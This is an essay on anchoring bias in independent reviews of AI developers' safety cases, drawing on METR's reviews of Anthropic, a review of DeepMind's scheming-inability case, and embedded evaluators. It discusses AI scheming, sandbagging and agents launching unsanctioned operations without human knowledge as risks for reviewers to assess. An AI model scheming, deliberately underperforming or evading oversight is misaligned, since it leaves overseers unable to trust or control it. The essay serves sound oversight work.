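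METR objected that the lowest answer, "unlikely," was far too broad, because someone who put the chance at 45 percent had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 1 in 1,000. Even if everyone answered "unlikely," the risk might therefore not be very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1 percent. Its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity also led it to doubt that people can judge such effects accurately.

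The framing may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title referred to the capability threshold, and its opening lines told employees that Anthropic would use the results to decide whether the model had reached it. The label on the main table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this might "anchor employees" toward understating the model's abilities. The label suggests an answer but gives no number, so this is a looser kind of anchoring than the experiments measure. The one prominent number in the question, 50 percent, would if anything have raised a low private estimate, but employees only had to tick a box.

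Following up with only the five who gave worrying answers could also distort the result. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But even neutral follow-up biases the result if it includes only people who gave one of the answers. Suppose 4 of 16 employees believe a model meets a threshold, and everyone has a one in five chance of ticking the wrong box. On average, 3.2 of the 4 believers and 2.4 of the other 12 will tick "yes". If the company talks to everyone who ticked "yes" and corrects every mistake, it will count an average of 3.2 believers instead of 4, because it never contacts the believers who ticked "no" by accident.

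One of the five respondents had never directly answered the question. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review because Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one. After follow-up, 15 people had put the chance below 50 percent and one had not said. METR dropped the issue from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

A reviewer who avoided reading Anthropic's conclusion could still encounter it in a more persuasive form, as the finding that none of 16 experts thought the model met the threshold. METR found the problems because it had the questions and the history of the answers.

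METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and said that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated research in any dangerous field.

That absence can be strong evidence. Suppose METR had thought there was a 10 percent chance that Opus 4.6 could automate such research, and that if it could, there was an 80 percent chance someone would have credibly reported it by then. Hearing no such report should reduce the 10 percent to about 2 percent. But an anchored reviewer might also look for new reasons to accept a conclusion after rejecting the old ones, so METR's published account is consistent with both anchoring and an independent judgement of the evidence.

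Three agreements in a row are only weak evidence that a reviewer is anchored. Suppose that nine in ten of a developer's safety claims are correct, that an independent reviewer agrees with exactly those, and that a completely anchored reviewer agrees with all of them. The independent reviewer would still have a 73 percent chance of agreeing three times in a row. Someone who started out thinking the two kinds of reviewer equally likely should therefore raise the chance of anchoring only from 50 to 58 percent. METR's objections are better evidence about deference, since a reviewer who left the decision to Anthropic would be unlikely to call its evidence inadequate. They are weaker evidence about anchoring, because a person can criticise an argument severely and still stay close to its conclusion.

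### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reached a harsher verdict after much less contact with the developer. It assessed Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

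The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. They then divided the work, worked out for themselves how the system could cause harm, and wrote three counterarguments. They tried to show that the system was not safe, to counter the tendency of a safety case's writers to look for confirmation. Nagtegaal and colleagues' participants did something similar on a much smaller scale when they listed two reasons why a number might be wrong.

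Google DeepMind's safety case had no quantitative target for reducing risk and didn't define "severe harm". The company had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that it still had to specify the scale of harm its case covered. To continue their review, they wrote their own definition, drawing on New York's RAISE Act, which uses figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and a British government scale, which uses 101 to 1,000 deaths or billions of pounds. They defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

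The developer gave no figure, so the reviewers took theirs from public bodies, as most regulators do when they set risk thresholds. This kept the company's choice of number from influencing them, but they did not work out from first principles how much harm should count as severe.

The reviewers' choice of damage limit affects their own argument. To dispute Google DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, they cite two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' definition, though both would if the limit were $100 million.

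Barrett and colleagues found important gaps in the case. It did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It listed reasons to doubt its argument but did not estimate the residual risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on them, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use.

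This verdict depends partly on a strict standard. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as exploratory research, and they judged it as if a release depended on it. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped develop for building and checking safety cases. They praised the case as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, and thought its gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

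The two teams answered different questions, so their different conclusions do not show that close contact with Anthropic led METR to agree with it, or that distance kept the other team independent. Barrett and colleagues asked whether the published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was good enough to support a decision, and concluded that it was not. They did not estimate how dangerous the model was. METR asked the same question about Anthropic's evidence, and in its third review it also answered no. It then gave a separate opinion on the risk itself, using evidence from elsewhere.

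Google DeepMind had not published an account of the system and its hazards, so the reviewers built their own instead of adopting one from the company. But because they had limited contact with the company, they could not find out whether the missing documents existed. They write that, with closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the information before spending more time on it.

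### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's stated level of misalignment risk rose during 2026, which allows a rough check of whether METR's followed. In a document from about April, Anthropic still called the overall risk "very low", but higher than before. In August it raised the level to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

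A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company also raised its risk level for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in one of its filters that it had missed for eleven months. Reviewers of earlier reports could not have learned of the gap by asking Anthropic, which didn't know about it. The risk level for automated research stayed at "low", with less confidence than before. It is unclear what level Anthropic claimed in February, because METR's third review describes the claim as "very low" but quotes a passage that calls the risk "low".

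METR reviewed the August report in two parts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi, apparently referring to this review, writes that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

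METR had much more access for the other part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

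METR's stated risk level moved from "very low" for Opus 4.6 to "low" for the July models, as Anthropic's did. METR may have followed the company's label, or both may have responded to more capable models and recent incidents. Because the evidence changed along with the label, the sequence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The August report would suit an experiment on anchoring. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, explains that Anthropic's arguments on misalignment supported a rating of "very low", and that the company chose "low" because it had become more uncertain. An honest report could therefore have carried either label with almost the same evidence. Researchers could give one group of reviewers a copy labelled "very low" and another group a copy labelled "low", then ask both for a probability. A difference between the groups' estimates would show how much the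 label affects reviewers, although some of that effect would be reasonable if they took the label as a sign of the company's confidence.

METR's work in the autumn also included a rare case where a developer and a reviewer both gave numbers, though for the speed of progress rather than risk. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before. He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

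METR apparently moved toward Anthropic's view and then past Anthropic's minimum figure. Learning from new evidence is a good explanation, because METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. But the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, and METR got its data from the company whose estimate it might have been checking. Without METR's own figure from before it saw the data, we can't calculate how much weight it gave to Anthropic's figure.

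### How much control the developer kept

METR's reviews also differed in what the developer could do to the published text. The table lists them with the Google DeepMind review.

| Review | Material from the developer | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Private evidence, checklist answers, one interview | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement |
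| METR, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to questions | Redaction and veto |
| Barrett and colleagues, April 2026 | Published safety case, one clarification | Comments on a draft |
| METR, May 2026 | Private supplement on the survey and monitoring | Redaction and veto |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report | Redaction and veto |
| METR, November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Redaction of private information |

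Anthropic never used its veto on these reviews. In March, METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how the company had trained its models, and METR made no redactions in the other reviews before November. An unused veto can still matter, because a reviewer who wants to publish may choose milder words from the start. That would make a review look more favourable without changing what the reviewer believed, and readers could mistake the result for anchoring.

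For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR chose the question itself instead of reviewing a conclusion that a developer had already written. It asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about the models' abilities and use, but had no right to approve the public report. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start such an operation on a small scale, but could not make it highly robust.

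This design removes the developer's opening claim, which might make the answer more independent. The answer sounds less reassuring than "very low", but a reviewer could accept both, because this one concerns whether something could begin, while Anthropic's reports concern whether it would contribute to a catastrophe. The companies also still supplied much of the evidence, which could carry their framing, as Anthropic's staff survey did.

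METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that some pressures on its review remained. Companies could withdraw silently before approving the release of their private information, so readers would not know if one had left after seeing an unwelcome draft. Companies could also redact private details, and METR disclosed this only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

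METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News. A reviewer that offends a developer could lose the access it needs for its work, though this pressure is closer to capture than to anchoring.

More access can also make a review harder for others to check. METR shared its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that METR had "complete independence" to reach its conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially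 sensitive and could help others speed up their research. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing if METR had given Anthropic's interpretation of the redacted evidence too much weight.

In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give six METR researchers the same access as employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit Anthropic and expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with its internal documents. Those documents include Anthropic's own risk reviews, so researchers short of time may read the company's judgment of a risk before forming their own.

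## What reviewers should receive, and in what order

A developer's risk estimate can't anchor a reviewer who hasn't seen it. The simplest remedy is to have reviewers study the evidence and write down their own estimate before they see the developer's. Forensic laboratories, auditors and drug regulators already use parts of this procedure, but we don't know of any trial of the whole procedure with people who review AI systems.

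Heron's safety case would reach the institute in three instalments.

| Instalment | What the reviewers receive | What they write down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System description and intended use | Ways the system could cause harm |
| 2 | The company's hazard analysis and raw test results, without its risk estimates | Their own risk estimate, its range and the weakest evidence |
| 3 | The company's estimate, stated doubts and full argument | Reasons for any change to their estimate |

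### Facts before conclusions

The reviewers first learn what Heron is, who may use it and for what. They then spend a day listing ways it could contribute to a biological attack, and only afterward open the company's hazard analysis and compare it with their list. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends this comparison. Reviewers who started from the company's three supporting claims might never think about theft of the model, because none of those claims covers it.

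The raw results may look less reassuring than a summary. Suppose the hired testers made 600 attempts to get past Heron's safeguards and succeeded 12 times, which gives the company's figure of one in fifty. A reviewer with the log would see 3 successes in 300 attempts in the first week and 9 in 300 in the second. The testers were improving, so their average success rate is a poor guide to what attackers could do with months of practice.

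The laboratory trial has a different weakness. Suppose 3 of 200 novices completed the tasks with Heron's help and 1 of 200 did so without it. The difference matches the company's figure of 1 in 100, but with so few successes, the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about 3 in 100. At 3 in 100, the risk would be 12 in a million even if the company's other figures were right, which is above its threshold of 10 in a million.

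The US Food and Drug Administration works with this level of detail. Companies seeking approval for a new drug submit data on individual patients, and the agency's statisticians rerun the main analyses and try others. They can check whether a result depends on a few unusual patients or on how the company handled data from patients who dropped out. A similar check on Heron might show that one of the three successful novices had worked in a laboratory before. Without that person, the effect would fall to about one in two hundred. The FDA's practice shows that a regulator can routinely analyze a developer's data itself. It is weak evidence about anchoring, because the statisticians usually receive the company's conclusions in the same application.

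Forensic science offers the best model for the order of reading. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. A government inquiry criticised the examiners for circular reasoning, in which features of Mayfield's print influenced what they saw in the print from the scene. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach at least partly in response.

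The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues developed a procedure of this kind, called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner describes the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the examiner may change the description afterwards, but only within limits, and must document any changes. An expanded version, described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, covers other kinds of expert, who start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information, so a pathologist examines the body before reading about the circumstances of the death.

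By these criteria, reviewers should receive Heron's test log early and the company's estimate last. The procedure suits safety reviews because it also covers information that is relevant but biasing. Reviewers can ignore a number from a wheel of fortune, but they will eventually have to read the developer's estimate.

The evidence for the bias is stronger than the evidence that this cure works. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with possible matches. They judged a face more similar when they read that the software had given it a high similarity score, although the scores were random. In that task, 74 percent picked someone as the criminal, and all the candidates were presumably innocent. The experiment did not test whether people do better if they judge the faces before they see the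 scores.

### An estimate on the record

After the second instalment, the institute writes down its own estimates. It thinks one attempt in ten would get past the safeguards, which puts the risk at 20 in a million per year. It considers anything from one in thirty to one in three plausible, so its range for the risk is about 7 to 67 in a million. The threshold of 10 in a million lies inside that range, so the institute knows its verdict is uncertain before the company has argued anything. If the reviewers later settle on 4 in a million, which is below their range, they will need a good reason.

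Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers estimate the residual risk, and decide which parts of the case are weakest, before reading the developer's view of either. They also want reviewers to judge for themselves how dangerous a failure would be, because that determines how rigorous the evidence has to be. If a developer then called a failure "major" when it could be catastrophic, as Boeing did, the reviewer would already have written down a different category.

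An early independent look can take little effort. When the six people on Barrett's team read Google DeepMind's case separately, their combined list of doubts included many of the problems they later worked out in detail. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more at this stage. The team went back to the list at the end and found a few points it had not pursued, such as the case's assumption that a model either can or can't scheme, when it might be able to scheme partially. The team might have forgotten these doubts without a written list.

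Financial auditors can also make an independent estimate. When a client estimates how much its customers will fail to repay, American auditing standards allow the auditor to test the client's method, compare the client's figure with an independent expectation, or check it against later events. But the standards don't require the auditor to form the expectation before seeing the client's figure, so an auditor can follow them and still be anchored. Checking against later events is also of little use for catastrophes that the regulator hopes will never occur.

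Reviewers may find it hard to produce a number. Barrett's team tried to estimate how much more likely Google DeepMind's test results would be if the company's claims were true than if they were false. The exercise made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the resulting numbers directly useful. The probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped, so the team graded the evidence in its main findings with words such as "weak" and "moderate".

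The institute may have the same trouble with Heron, but it can honestly give a range that spans a factor of 100. If it gives no figure, the decision-maker will have only the company's.

### Explaining a change of mind

The third instalment contains the company's estimate of 4 in a million and its argument. The company suspends accounts after repeated forbidden requests but had exempted the testers, so real attackers would lose their accounts and get less practice. The institute had read about suspensions in the system description but had not connected them with the testers' improvement. It accepts part of the argument, since attackers can open new accounts, and changes its figure from one in ten to one in twenty-five. Its risk estimate falls to 8 in a million, and it approves Heron.

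The record should contain both figures and the reason for the change. On a logarithmic scale, the institute has moved 57 percent of the way from its own figure to the company's, and a critic can ask whether the point about suspended accounts justifies moving that far. If the reviewers had written only that the company's estimate "appears reasonable", the institute should have kept its 20 in a million and refused. Reviewers may also give weight to the company's number itself, for example because its earlier estimates proved accurate, but they should say how much and cite those estimates.

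Reviewers who keep their original number should also explain why. People often give advice too little weight, and someone who has committed to a number in writing may defend it out of pride.

This is also the time to use the consider-the-opposite exercise that reduced anchoring among British public employees in Nagtegaal and colleagues' experiment. Before settling on a final figure, each reviewer would list two reasons why 4 in a million might be too low. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested a similar technique in 2000 on German car mechanics and dealers, who heard a high or low value for a used car before giving their own. The suggested value had less influence on experts who first had to think of arguments against it.

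Warnings have worked less well. Explaining the bias to nursing staff made no detectable difference in Cantarelli and colleagues' experiment. In experiments Wilson and colleagues published in 1996, students remained anchored after a warning that a number might influence them. Researchers have tested both remedies on working professionals, though not on anyone reviewing a safety case, and only asking for counterarguments clearly helped. Listing only reasons why a figure is too low could still mislead reviewers if an unusually cautious company had set it too high.

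### What the file should contain

The order of reading won't protect a reviewer if the developer has left out the unfavourable evidence. The table lists what the institute should ask for and when to read it.

| Information | When | What it helps the reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios, including those the company dismissed | Second instalment | Whether the analysis leaves out a route to harm |
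| Full test results, including failures | Second | Whether the summary is representative |
| Test methods and sources of uncertainty | Second | Whether the tests measure the right thing |
| Rejected safeguards and designs, with their costs | Second | Whether a lower risk was achievable |
| Internal dissent | Facts second, estimates third | Whether people who know the system disagree |
| Reasons for the company's threshold | Third | Whether it reflects cost, feasibility or preference |
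| Comparison risks from other industries | Before any case arrives | Whether the regulator's threshold is unusually lax or strict |

For each test, Barrett and colleagues ask for the prompts, tools, success criteria and model version, an explanation of how the company chose its pass marks, and any measures it took to stop the model from deliberately underperforming. They also want examples of failures and near misses, and a statement of what evidence would overturn the conclusion, which gives reviewers something specific to look for. Heron's company might say, for example, that it would withdraw its case if more than one attempt in twenty got past the safeguards. At one in twenty, with the company's other two figures unchanged, the risk reaches 10 in a million.

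A report of no failures means little unless someone looked for them properly. In its 2025 review, METR recommended that if Anthropic wanted to rely on not having seen any incidents, it should put more effort into finding and documenting them, and share them with reviewers. Tests also can't establish very small probabilities on their own. Barrett and colleagues note that safety engineers often need failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. To be 95 percent confident of a probability that low from testing alone, a company would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. With fewer trials, it has to extrapolate, and reviewers need to see how it did so.

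A company can easily leave out internal dissent because nobody outside knows it exists. METR read an internal team's draft review and also asked Anthropic whether any employee had used the whistleblowing process to raise concerns about the risk report. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of the company breaking its safety policy in relation to sabotage. A dissenting employee's risk estimate could also anchor the institute, in the opposite direction, so it belongs in the third instalment.

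The regulator should collect the comparison risks itself, because a developer could truthfully compare Heron with the British transport standard and leave out the far stricter Swiss one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of independent auditors with access to confidential information. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the ones a company has selected. They would also see internal risk assessments, decision records and versions of the model without safeguards, and would run tests that the company could neither watch nor influence. The company could correct factual errors but not put undue pressure on the conclusions.

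Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they recommend as a minimum for frontier AI, an audit takes a few weeks and the auditor largely trusts what the company says. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors work for months, draw their conclusions mainly from direct evidence and verify most or all of a safety case. The two highest levels aim to detect deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues consider them not yet feasible. The institute's independent estimate of Heron's risk would need something close to the second level, because a reviewer who trusts the company's account of the evidence has mostly the company's reasons to work with.

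If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow. In Heron's case, if the company withheld the testers' log, the institute could assume that one attempt in three would succeed, the worst figure in its range. That would put the estimated risk at 67 in a million and give the company a strong reason to hand over the log.

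### What embedded evaluators can see

Since September 2026, some evaluators have begun working inside the companies they assess. Anthropic proposed the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it with "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model, shortly before release, miss dangers that arise earlier, and cites the July attack on Hugging Face as an example. Final tests also reveal little about a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the evaluating.

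Anthropic opened its systems to six METR researchers in October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they have office space, company computers and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees can talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

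Other evaluators have weaker rights at Anthropic than METR does. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report at the lowest of the company's three access levels, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reviewers of a case like Heron's would therefore currently have weaker rights too.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's offer of source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved versions of models from different points in training, and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or OpenAI's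 controls on them. Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work.

Several researchers think these terms are much narrower than Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. When approached by someone OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and said it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

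Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) is more positive in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise.

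The rule about approved employees matters most for internal dissent. An engineer who thinks the company's risk estimate is ten times too low may not be on the list, and may not want OpenAI to know about the conversation.

Public debate has focused on how much evaluators can see and publish, and has barely addressed when they learn the company's conclusions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This gives them a precise question, and trying to falsify a claim resembles the consider-the-opposite exercise, but they also start from the developer's answer. Even without this approach, evaluators who work in a company's offices for months will probably hear what its staff think the risk is.

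A regulator could deal with this by having embedded evaluators collect the evidence, check that it is complete and remove the company's estimates, while a separate team outside the company makes the independent estimate. Brundage and colleagues mention a similar arrangement in company mergers, where "clean teams" read confidential information but take no part in the decisions it could influence. The embedded evaluators would have to pass on the facts without their own verdict, because that verdict would otherwise anchor the outside team.

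### Thresholds that everyone has seen

Staged disclosure can blind reviewers only to numbers they don't already know, so it can't hide a published threshold. California requires large developers to publish their thresholds, and reviewers will probably have read them long before a safety case arrives. Reviewers may also know a developer's risk estimates already, from an earlier report on a similar model or an interview with the chief executive.

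The regulator needs its own numerical risk threshold before it receives a safety case. British nuclear inspectors already have such thresholds. This number will also anchor reviewers, but it is a better anchor than the developer's because the regulator does not profit from a lax threshold and no company can change that number by making a bolder proposal in its case.

The regulator can also test how much its threshold depends on what its officials read first. It could ask two groups of officials, working separately, what yearly probability they would accept for an attack that kills 1,000 people. One group would first see the level that the British transport standard treats as acceptable for accidents of that size, 1 in a million, and the other would see the Swiss standard's level, 1 in 100 billion. Suppose the first group's answers average 3 in 10 million and the second group's average 3 in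 10 billion. The levels differ by five powers of ten and the average answers by three, so the anchoring index is 0.6. The officials would then know that they don't have a settled view and should work out the costs and benefits before they publish a figure. An index near zero would give the public more reason to trust the threshold.

### Staff and time

Independent work takes time and money. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round of comments on one published safety case. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level, $1 million or more at the next, and possibly several million dollars a year at the highest levels. Developers also want to release their models quickly.

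But any serious review would involve most of this expense, and staging adds only a fraction. If two reviewers each spent a week on a separate estimate, they would add about 12 percent to a review of four person-months, and the rest of the team could read the whole file from the start. A $1 million audit would be 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that California's law covers, though someone would have to make sure that paying for it gave the company no influence over the result.

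Rushing a review can be worse than spending enough time on it. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A regulator relying on such output would have little basis for its own estimate and might fall back on the developer's.

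If an institute can't make independent estimates for every model, it should make them for the models that could cause the most harm and for cases where a small change in the estimate would alter the verdict. Someone who has read the company's estimate, but is not one of the two blind reviewers, would need to identify the close cases.

### What a reviewer loses by waiting

A reviewer who reads the test results without the developer's reasoning may misunderstand them. The institute's first estimate for Heron was too high because it overlooked the suspended accounts. If the institute had kept that estimate, it would have refused a useful product for a bad reason. Barrett's team also spent effort on a description of the system that Google DeepMind might have been able to supply at once.

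With staging, reviewers still receive the developer's reasoning, but later. The delay need not apply to facts, so reviewers should be able to ask questions during the first two instalments. For example, the company can say whether the testers' accounts followed the same rules as customers' accounts without mentioning its risk estimate. A member of the institute's staff who isn't involved in estimating the risk could pass on the questions and remove any risk figures from the replies.

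Reviewers may still give the company's argument too little weight, even if they understand it when they finally read it. The institute can check for this by having other reviewers read the complete case, including the estimate, from the start. If both groups reach similar final figures, the reading order made little difference in that case. If the figures differ, the groups can compare their written reasons before the institute decides. If the institute assigned reviewers to the two groups at random and kept the figures from every case, it would eventually have a trial of staged disclosure, which nobody has yet run.
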